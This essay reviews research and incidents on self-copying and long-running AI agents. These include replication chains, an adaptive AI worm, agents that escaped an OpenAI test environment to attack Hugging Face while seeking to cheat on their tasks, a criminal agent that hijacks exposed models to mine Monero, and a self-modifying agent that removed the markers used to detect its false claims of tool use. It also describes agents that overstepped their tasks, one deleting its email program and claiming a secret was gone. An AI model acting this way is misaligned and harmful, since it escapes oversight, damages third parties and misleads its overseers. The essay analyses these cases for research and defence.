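The longest demonstration used Qwen3.6-27B and four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers started the model on the first machine with a single prompt and did not intervene again. The model copied itself to the second machine, and each new copy did the same to the next machine until one reached the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

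One successful chain shows that success is possible, but not how often it happens. In separate tests with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate excluding refusals was 19 per cent on the first machine, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. At those rates, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three machines if each copy had only one attempt. The machines had different flaws, so the falling rates do not necessarily mean that the copies were getting worse. The model also refused the task in 327 of 421 runs on the third machine, and a refusal ends a chain as a crash does.

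A copy that can keep trying has much better odds of replacing itself. Palisade found that each replication took between 30 and 60 minutes. If an attempt takes an hour and one in three succeeds, a copy needs about three hours on average to replace itself. In the epidemic model, the population would grow if copies typically lasted longer than that. Even Mirai's short infections lasted 12 hours on average. But this calculation assumes that each copy always has a weak target available, as in Palisade's experiment. If finding each target took a month, a copy would need to keep its own host for months.

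### Seven days on a closed network

In a study led from the University of Toronto, researchers let an AI worm choose its own targets and gave it a week to spread. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes 15 separate runs on a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, Windows computers and household-type devices. The researchers gave every machine at least one known type of weakness. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data-centre processor.

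On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines per run and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Across all runs, about one in three attempts on a machine (306 of 954) produced a new copy. Guan and colleagues describe individual attempts as fragile, but other copies could keep trying a difficult machine until one succeeded.

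The result is weaker evidence that the worm could keep its own model running. Five machines in the network were meant to have processors for a language model, but the researchers did not have enough for every run. In the main experiments, all the copies instead sent their requests to a shared pool that the researchers maintained. The seven-day runs therefore show that the rest of the worm could operate for a week while somebody else kept the model available. In a separate test with real processors attached, the worm set up both a working model and a new copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

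The containment system also protected the worm from some kinds of software rot. The researchers blocked traffic from leaving the laboratory and replaced the internet with a store of saved files. The worm could download only the saved versions of libraries, so an outside developer's update could not break it. On the real internet, it would have to handle changes to those libraries.

The researchers put these barriers outside the virtual machines because the agent had changed its own code several times after failures, and it might have been able to disable any safeguard stored alongside that code. Other software monitored the barriers and restored them if they failed. A further check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test network. The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide.

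### Assistants that kept asking for help

Two longer trials in 2026 used OpenClaw agents, which keep notes and can run scheduled tasks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six of these agents around the clock in February, each on its own virtual machine. Four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 researchers gave them ordinary tasks and tried to make them fail.

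The machines stayed on, but people started most of the agents' actions. OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default so that it can continue unfinished work, but the agents rarely did this and usually asked their owners for detailed instructions. One asked even though its owner had told it to act independently.

They also needed frequent repairs. One agent told to check its email kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had said when it should stop. Its owner spent several days adjusting the instruction before it worked. Before 10 February, scheduled tasks often failed to start, and someone usually had to notice the failure and restart the task. An upgrade to OpenClaw fixed the fault that day, so for this repair the agents depended on OpenClaw's developers as well as on their owners.

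Another agent disabled its own email. A researcher who was not its owner asked it to keep a secret, then to delete the message containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single messages, so it removed its whole email program and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still on the email provider's server, and the owner had to reinstall the program by hand. Without an owner, the agent would have had no email until it noticed and fixed the mistake itself.

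Shapira and colleagues also tried to trap agents in loops. They told two agents to respond to each other's messages with a thought and a question, and the conversation went on for about an hour before the agents ended it. When asked to monitor a file, an agent started two small programs with no stopping condition and reported that the set-up was complete. These unmaintained programs could have kept using the machine long after the task no longer mattered.

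The agents' dependence on their owners may have come partly from their instructions. OpenClaw's standard instructions described the agent as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation, according to *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026). In late April 2026, the researchers removed this text from their own agents and told them instead that they were artificial life. The agents then started far more activities without receiving a message from anyone. The researchers made other changes around the same time, so they cannot say how much of the increase came from the new instructions.

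### Twelve weeks on an allowance

OpenLife is the longest of these trials and the only one designed to make agents cover their own costs. Each of its six agents had a budget that shrank whenever it called a language model, and the researchers counted an agent as dead when its budget ran out. The agents had no assigned task, but they could use websites, write programs, send messages and receive payments. By mid-June 2026 the project had been running for about twelve weeks, with one outage that the researchers left out of their activity figures.

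The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers gave them a basic income of $15 a day. Without it, the trial would probably have ended about halfway through.

The first income came in mid-June, on the project's 85th day. An agent called sami had collected 20 of its essays into a book, and a stranger bought a copy for $5. That equalled eight hours of the allowance, which had totalled more than $500 between 9 May and the sale. In the earlier formula for how long an agent's money lasts, the agents' earnings were close to zero, so their survival depended almost entirely on their savings and costs.

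Early in the project, the researchers woke sami every five minutes, even at night. Each time, the agent read its notes to recover its identity and what it had been doing, then went back to sleep. Each waking cost only a few cents, but together they used most of the day's budget. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. A worm can check in every five minutes at almost no cost to its operator, but each check-in costs money when an agent must call a language model.

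Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the low earnings. The first is that the internet is designed for people, with telephone checks at sign-up and puzzles meant to keep programs out, so the researchers had to create the agents' accounts. The second is that the agents could not work steadily towards their own survival. They were much better at solving problems they were given than at finding the problems they needed to solve to stay funded.

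The agents did adapt in some ways. After mass posting brought little response, they wrote less and chose more suitable sites. One agent used an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. The agents then began to record how far they trusted each contact, and when one discovered that a marketplace for odd jobs was a scam, it warned the others. They also planned for the group to confirm that an agent's machine had stopped working before an encrypted copy could move elsewhere.

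People repaired failures and made technical changes that the agents had requested, with the help of a seventh agent that worked under human supervision. They could also stop any agent at any time. The twelve weeks therefore show how long a group of agents can last with money and technical support, but provide little evidence of how soon the first unrepaired failure would have stopped one.

Two of the six agents used Claude, two used Gemini, one used GPT, and one used a model on a local machine. This mix gave the group some protection, because if one company had retired its model or closed the project's account, the agents using other models could have continued.

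Simulated businesses are a cheaper way to test some of the same skills. In Vending-Bench, for example, an agent runs a simulated vending machine over a long period, ordering stock and setting prices. The researchers pay the real bills however the business does, so such tests show more about an agent's judgement over long tasks than about whether it can keep itself online.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

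The clearest case of agents running for days without human direction was an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but many got out. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

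METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructed what the agents did from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 1,200 agents had found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal system that supplied them with software. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not produce the answer. They began looking for ways to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face hoping to learn how the test judged their work.

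The first of these agents started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and many ran for several days. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. An agent from the first group that stopped then would have run for a little over four days. METR thinks an outside process killed the agents, because they had not expected to run out of budget together, but it does not know what the process was.

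The attack continued for another day without its coordinators, until Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out on 13 July. Its records contain about 17,600 of the intruders' actions, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of the 13th, and Hugging Face estimates that they spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Agents also remained active on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that a security alert on 19 July led the company to begin stopping the test runs.

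The message board let work continue after individual agents had stopped. The agent that set up the main board handed its notes to a newcomer ten hours later, because the newcomer had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then assigned work to hundreds of others. For four days, the group resembled a population of computer worms in that its goals and knowledge survived as members dropped out. But the group could not create replacements for those members. OpenAI had started every agent and was paying for its processors.

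Communication between agents also resumed soon after the board was lost. Agents in earlier training runs had left their first message in the same system on 12 May. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the system after a failure and accidentally erased all the messages. Within a day of the new tests starting, new agents had discovered how to leave messages again. They needed nothing from the old board, because OpenAI was running similar models in similar surroundings.

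### Why nobody stopped them sooner

OpenAI was responsible for these agents but did not know what they were doing. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Employees had seen an agent use a message board and reach the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July failure did not realise how widespread the problem was.

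Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system but did not yet identify its source. According to the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI found out when, after its own investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because they had been used in the attack.

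The agents in this incident were therefore more like agents that a company has forgotten to switch off than agents that have escaped and support themselves. They needed no money, and OpenAI maintained the machines they ran on, so they could spend almost all their effort on the attack.

The agents did little upkeep, with mixed results. They built shared tools and warned one another when their virtual machines restarted, but some crashed their own machines while experimenting. In early July, agents sent so many requests to the software system that it failed, which led OpenAI to investigate and erase their messages. After Hugging Face cut off their access, one agent concluded that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover. A self-supporting agent would need to recognise that it had been locked out and find another host before losing its own.

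The agents also spent days on a problem that did not exist. Most already had the answer to OpenAI's test because they had worked out how the test generated it, but they did not submit it because they wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found it. The 198 tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved before the incident made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, though none of them should have kept an agent busy indefinitely. Agents in other trials stopped too early or forgot what they were doing, whereas these agents kept working long after it could help them.

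METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they made mistakes that the researchers sometimes noticed only later. The transcripts cover just over 90 per cent of the activity on the message board, and METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. These problems affect METR's account of the motives of the agents it studied more than its estimate of the attack's length, since Hugging Face's own records show a similar period.

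### Mining with other people's models

Criminals have also built an agent that can run without supervision, but nobody outside the group knows how long it has run that way. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the security company Symantec captured the agent's instructions in the summer of 2026. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected language model, and the agent tried to use it.

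The agent looks for models that their owners have left open to the internet and uses them to plan its attacks. It can search for victims, steal login details, install software that mines the cryptocurrency Monero, and reinfect machines after their owners have cleaned them. Its instructions allow up to 100,000 actions without human approval, which would take more than eleven days at one action every ten seconds.

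This is only a limit that the operators set. Symantec's decoy did not carry out the agent's commands, so the researchers saw what the agent planned but not a complete attack. The agent may have run for weeks elsewhere or failed within minutes.

People built and operated the agent, so it had someone to maintain it. But its design removes one of the largest costs of running an agent, because the owner of the hijacked model pays for the processors, much as the owner of an infected router pays for its electricity. Because the agent uses strangers' models, no AI company can stop it by closing its operators' account. But an owner who notices the extra use can cut off the agent's access, and the agent must then find another model.

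According to Poireault, Symantec found none of the individual techniques new and was more concerned that one agent combined them. Someone with little skill could give the agent a goal and leave it to work.

### Weeks of agents against years of worms

The Safety Report's judgement is out of date for periods of several days, because the Toronto worm and OpenAI's agents both operated for that long with nobody directing them. But none of these runs contradicts it for periods of months or years, since even the agents in the twelve-week trial needed an allowance and regular repairs.

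The evidence on worms covers much longer periods than the evidence on AI agents. Asghari and colleagues had more than five years of records on the Conficker worm. Researchers measured Conficker's half-life on machines whose owners might clean or replace them, and no published trial has left self-copying AI agents alone for months under those conditions. Agents have so far copied themselves mainly on machines that researchers prepared, and the agents that ran longest did not have to copy themselves.

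Even a short trial can put an upper limit on the failure rate if it includes enough agents. If agents fail at a constant rate and none fails during the trial, then with 95 per cent confidence the true rate is below about 3/T a week, where T is the number of agents multiplied by the number of weeks. For example, if six agents ran for twelve weeks without help, T would be 72, the failure rate would be below about 0.042 a week, and the half-life would be at least about 17 weeks.

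To be equally confident that agents last as long as Conficker, with its half-life of 77 weeks, researchers would need about 333 agent-weeks of unattended running without a failure. They could get this from 28 agents in twelve weeks, or from six agents in a little over a year. OpenLife's data don't reach even the smaller figure, because its agents had failures and people repaired them.

A short trial of many agents can miss failures that a longer trial would catch, because some failures happen only when something expires or is withdrawn. A web certificate issued now can last up to 200 days, a domain name often comes up for renewal after a year, and AI companies may keep a model available for more than a year before retiring it. Twenty-eight agents that started together could all complete a twelve-week trial before reaching any of these deadlines, and then all stop at the first one.

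## Whether models that repair their own code escape the limit

An agent that reached one of these deadlines on its own might still survive if it could repair itself. Self-repair is a program's ability to diagnose and fix its own failures, including by adapting its code to new surroundings. Conficker could not do this. Its operators had to write a new version when defenders blocked the old one, and the worm did not change after April 2009.

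AI models can already fix a good deal of broken software. But software rot is only one of several things that stop autonomous programs from running, and the long-lived worms mostly declined for other reasons.

### What a repair can fix

Self-repair helps most when a program's surroundings change, because a model that writes code may be able to adapt the program to a new library or a changed website. The same skill helps a new copy start on a machine unlike the last one. Self-repair helps only slightly with the other causes of program failure.

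| Cause of death | Where self-repair helps | Where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Changed surroundings | New library versions, changed formats, unfamiliar hardware | A service that has closed and has no substitute |
| Cleaned or replaced hosts | Getting new copies to work on other machines | The copy that the owner has removed |
| Lost control servers | Little to repair if the copies take no orders | An address that now belongs to somebody else |
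| Deliberate disruption | Faults in the copies that remain | Seized servers and closed accounts |
| Exhausted money or computing power | Waste, such as waking too often | Rent that is due, or memory that a device lacks |

Better code does little for an agent that is short of money. The OpenLife agents changed how often they woke and where they posted, but they still needed their allowance.

An agent also can't repair itself when its model is unavailable, which can happen if a company closes the agent's account or if the agent runs its own model and nothing restarts it after a crash. A human maintainer could still work on the program after either failure.

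In the earlier example, a program that needed ten outside services had an 8 per cent chance of lasting five years. If an agent could fix four out of five failures, each service's effective risk would fall from 5 per cent a year to 1 per cent, and the chance of lasting five years would rise to 0.99^50, or 61 per cent. If one of the ten services supplied the agent's model, the agent could not repair that service, and the chance would be 0.95^5 × 0.99^45, or 49 per cent.

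### How well AI repairs ordinary software

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that searched widely used open-source programs for security flaws and wrote patches without human help. According to DARPA's announcement, the organisers had planted 70 flaws, and the systems found 54 of them and patched 43. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11 of those. The average task cost about $152.

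Agents can rewrite their own programs too. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues let a coding agent propose changes to itself, tested each new version on programming problems, and built further changes on the versions that still worked. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real faults in open-source software, up from 20 per cent at the start. The agent changed the tools and routines around its language model but not the model itself.

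By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the work suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original.

In each of these cases, the agents had a test that showed whether they had succeeded. Most software rot can be tested this way, because a repaired program either starts or does not. Success is harder to check in other kinds of upkeep. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face was locked out, but it assumed the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover, a mistake that no error message would have corrected.

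The underlying skills are improving fast. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the tasks that models could reliably complete alone were about four minutes long in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. That length has recently doubled about every four months. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's software. The company still employs engineers, however, and they ship about eight times as much code each quarter as they did before 2025.

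These tests are weaker evidence about maintenance over years, because they cover only single repairs or a series of improvements that researchers score. A maintainer makes many small repairs, any of which can break something that used to work. Repairs also tend to make later ones harder, as Lehman's second law predicts.

### Nine types of hardware and fifteen TV boxes

Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, studied models that had to get software working on an unfamiliar machine, the case that matters most for a self-copying agent. They ran several experiments with different models, and no single model did everything in them.

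In the hardware test, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, had to get a second model, Llama 3.1-8B, running on nine types of machine. They included a Mac, a computer with a gaming graphics card and a small circuit board made for AI projects, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight of the nine. Ordinary malware such as Hajime can spread only to the types of processor for which its author prepared a version in advance.

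The researchers also let small models leave notes for later copies about the problems they had met. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that success at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. The 84 per cent comes from the best of the later generations, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Even so, later copies benefited from the failures of earlier ones, which copies of Conficker never did.

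Another experiment tested whether very cheap hardware could run a capable model at all. The researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each. Each box has only 4 gigabytes of memory, so they split Gemma 4, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across all 15. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-token paragraph would take about 13 minutes. The researchers split and installed the model themselves, so the experiment did not test self-repair.

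A large botnet of such boxes would still have little computing power. According to 华尔街见闻, the researchers estimate that two million devices, about as many as Kimwolf had at its peak, could run 133,000 copies of the model. Together the copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 H100 processors. At the speed the researchers measured, they would produce only about 52,000, so the estimate must assume somewhat faster boxes. Renting 40 H100s at an illustrative $1 an hour each would cost about $350,000 a year. The botnet's owner, however, would pay no rent, and no company could switch the botnet off.

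### GLM-5.2 on eight simulated devices

In the experiment closest to full replication, the researchers put a worm on one of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, behind a firewall. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working 8-billion-parameter model on each. With GLM-5.2 directing it, the worm reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models managed individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

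Two simplifications made the task easier. Each simulated device had an open port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 was also too large for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains.

The separate server is the more important of the two for upkeep because it diagnosed and repaired every copy, and the 8-billion-parameter model that the worm installed could not have taken over that work. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread, much as the original Mirai could no longer infect anything once its loader had closed. The copies would have stayed on their machines as working language models with nothing to direct them.

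Zhou and Freeman expect this dependence to end. They roughly estimate that if models with fewer than 30 billion parameters keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026. That date is less than four weeks away, and no well-known result published since October shows a model of that size completing the whole cycle. Such a model would also need far more memory than one TV box has, so each working copy would have to run across a group of boxes.

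A copy of a model split across a group of machines is fragile because it needs all of them. If it runs on 15 machines and each stays available for 30 days on average, it loses one every two days. If the machines last only 12 hours, like the routers Mirai infected, it loses one every 48 minutes. Spare machines that hold the same pieces of the model would help, but each copy would then need more machines.

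A model small enough for a single cheap device is much less capable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model wrote about 13 tokens a second and passed six of eight checks. Saxton had told it to refuse requests for any device not on a list of three, but it produced a command to switch on an unlisted garage light. Saxton thought a version four times larger would probably have passed that check, but it needed more memory than the computer could spare.

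That test used six prompts on one evening, but its result fits the larger study, where the models that completed the whole task were too big for the devices they spread to.

### Kurtzer's objections

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, thinks the experiments did not show what Anthropic's headline suggested. He wrote on X that they contained no self-replication, hacking or agency, and he called the experiment "engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, he pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the programs, and that the researchers explicitly told the programs to spread and deliberately left the target machines open.

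According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* made similar criticisms. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took the study as a reminder to watch for when models gain such abilities.

Zhou and Freeman don't appear to have answered Kurtzer directly, but their original post concedes much of this. They describe the open port and the separate server, and they write, in a line Saxton quotes, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether success in such a simplified test is a good reason to expect a full rogue replicator within months.

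The objections don't all count equally against self-repair. Because the instruction was to spread, it remains unclear whether a model would do so on its own initiative, but people have written worms for decades and could give a model the same instruction. The open port affects how many real devices a copy could reach, so it makes b, the rate of new infections in the equation for a worm's spread, look higher than it would be. Neither objection affects the hardware test, where the difficulty was getting a model to run once it had access.

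A more serious objection is that the copies did not replicate themselves. One model solved the problems, and a different model, on different machines, multiplied. An agent can do without a maintainer only if its copies can make the repairs, and the study includes only a forecast about whether they can.

### Whether errors build up across copies

Each new copy of an agent may inherit every earlier mistake and add its own. The model's weights are unlikely to deteriorate, because computers copy files exactly and can check the copies. But errors can enter through the notes, settings and code that the agent changes.

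Models sometimes make bad repairs. A blog's notes on the Fudan University paper *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* describe models that shut down their own language-model server because they suspected that another program, actually the copy they were trying to create, was interfering with it. Some models restarted the whole computer when they got stuck. Either mistake could permanently stop a program that nobody maintains.

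An agent can also disable the check that detects a fault instead of fixing the fault. Zhang and colleagues asked their self-modifying agent to stop falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers used to detect false claims. An unsupervised agent that disabled a warning this way would record a success in its notes, and later copies would have no reason to check for the fault again.

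How much such errors matter depends on whether the faulty copies can still reproduce. Suppose that each copy has a 2 per cent chance of picking up a fault that it can't fix. After 50 copies in a row, only 36 per cent of the lines of descent would be free of faults. But if a fault stops a copy from spreading, that line ends and the sound copies continue. If each sound copy leaves R new copies before its host loses it, and a share u of them are faulty, the number of sound copies grows as long as

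R(1 − u) > 1

If R is 1.5, the population can grow even when almost a third of new copies are faulty, but if R is 1.02, faults in one copy out of fifty are enough to stop growth. Errors are therefore most dangerous to a population that is barely replacing itself, as Mirai was in early 2018, with 1.0033 new infections for each old one.

Faults that don't interfere with copying can build up without limit. An agent might forget its original task, or lose the ability to earn money, and keep spreading. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Richards (2026) started with random 32-byte programs that changed through mutation and by interacting in pairs. When programs that calculated a mathematical expression correctly got more chances to interact, the abilities to copy and calculate developed together. Programs this small are only a loose parallel for AI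 agents, but the experiment suggests that a population keeps a useful skill when the skill helps its members reproduce.

Evidence from AI agents is limited and mixed. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that success rates fell from one machine to the next, but the machines had different flaws, which could explain the decline. In Zhou and Freeman's test, success rose over the generations because the notes helped. Nobody has published a run of hundreds of generations, which would be long enough to reveal slowly accumulating errors.

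### The cost and visibility of repairs

A conventional worm uses almost no computing power to stay as it is, but an agent that repairs itself has to run a language model for each repair, which is slow on cheap hardware. If a repair takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning and code, the 15 TV boxes would need about 14 hours to generate them, longer than an average Mirai infection lasted. Saxton's home computer could do it in 26 minutes, but the model it ran could not keep to a list of three devices.

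An agent on stolen hardware does not pay for the computing it uses to repair its code. Companies that defend themselves with AI agents must pay for every token, an imbalance that Forrester, a technology consultancy, calls brutal in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*. But a stolen processor still has a limited speed. A copy makes no new copies while it repairs its code, and it may lose its host before it finishes.

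Running a model may also draw attention. If a model is split across several machines, they must exchange data for every token they produce, and a provider could notice that traffic. Repeated failures also leave traces. OpenAI's agents, for example, prompted an investigation when they overloaded an internal system.

The owner of a home device may see nothing unusual. Saxton's computer kept doing its normal job while the model ran. It warmed from 54 to 68 degrees but did not slow itself down. A model that took up most of a TV box's memory would be harder to overlook because films would stutter, much as Windows failures exposed the file viruses of the 1990s.

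A worm can also divide its computing work unevenly among hosts, as in the Toronto experiments, where the copies shared a pool of processors. Fewer hosts then need to be powerful, but the worm again has a central point that defenders can find and switch off.

### Patching by defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before a worm reaches them. Repair was already cheap in 2025, at DARPA's average of about $152 a task, and models have since become stronger. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find more than ten thousand flaws in networks believed to be highly secure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Anthropic held the model back from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave organisations such as CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorgan Chase access to strengthen their systems.

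That lead may be short. In April 2026, one person quoted by Fortune (2026) predicted that China would have a comparable model in five or six months and that an open-source version would follow within a year or two. A self-copying agent could use the open-source version too.

Faster patching helps less against an adaptive worm than it would have against Conficker, which spread across the internet through a single flaw. The worm that Guan and colleagues built works out a separate attack for each target, so fixing one flaw does not stop it. Fortune (2026) reports that the worm could also use newly published security notices to attack flaws that were not in its model's training data. A notice that tells owners what to patch therefore also increases the risk to those who don't patch.

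The main difficulty has always been getting owners to act. AI can speed up writing a patch, but Conficker lasted because people were slow to install one that already existed. Off-brand TV boxes are a harder problem because many get no updates from their makers, so there would be no way to deliver even a perfect fix written by AI.

Defensive AI should therefore help most where someone can patch many machines at once. Deutsche Telekom did this with its customers' routers in 2016, and cloud companies and large businesses can do it with their own servers. Those servers also have the powerful processors that a capable agent needs. If they become much harder to break into, self-copying agents may be left with neglected household devices, which are numerous but have little computing power.

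Kurtzer has argued that once models can examine old programs and devices' built-in software at scale, makers can no longer rely on keeping flaws hidden, and open code that people can patch becomes essential. If so, volunteers might fix devices that manufacturers have abandoned, though owners would still have to install the fixes. David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who did not take part in the worm study, told Scientific American that it should prompt researchers to develop countermeasures as fast as possible. Anthropic advises hardening systems and also preparing for a world in which such replicators "are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

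### How fast clean-up would have to be

Zhou and Freeman expect a population of small self-copying models to double in a matter of days. Suppose, for illustration, that it doubles every three days when nobody removes any copies. It then grows by a factor of 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each day. To stop the growth, owners and defenders have to remove a share f of the copies each day such that

1.26(1 − f) = 1

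This gives f = 0.21, so they must remove about 21 per cent of all copies every day. The equivalent continuous rate, as used in the Kephart–White equation, is (ln 2)/3, or 0.231 a day, or 1.62 a week. That is about 180 times the net rate at which Conficker's infections fell in the median country, which was 0.009 a week.

| Doubling time | Copies to remove each day | Required rate as a multiple of Conficker's net decline |
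|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50% | about 540 |
| 3 days | 21% | about 180 |
| 7 days | 9% | about 77 |
| 30 days | 2.3% | about 18 |

The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the 1.62 a week counts every removal, while Conficker's 0.009 is a net rate, already reduced by reinfection. The required rate would be 85 times the actual removal rate if owners were removing Conficker at 0.019 a week, as in the earlier example, and 16 times if they were removing it at 0.1 a week and reinfection offset most of those removals.

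The calculation also applies only to the early stage of an outbreak, before growth slows because many of the vulnerable devices already have a copy.

The task is less hopeless than a multiple of 180 implies, because Conficker's hosts were unusually stable. A population that would double every three days without removals grows only if copies last more than about 4.3 days (1/0.231) on average. Conficker easily lasted that long on Windows computers, but Mirai lasted an average of only 12 hours on routers. That is a removal rate of 2 a day, almost nine times the rate needed to stop growth. On hosts like those routers, each AI copy would leave about 0.12 successors, and the population would die out within days even if defenders did nothing.
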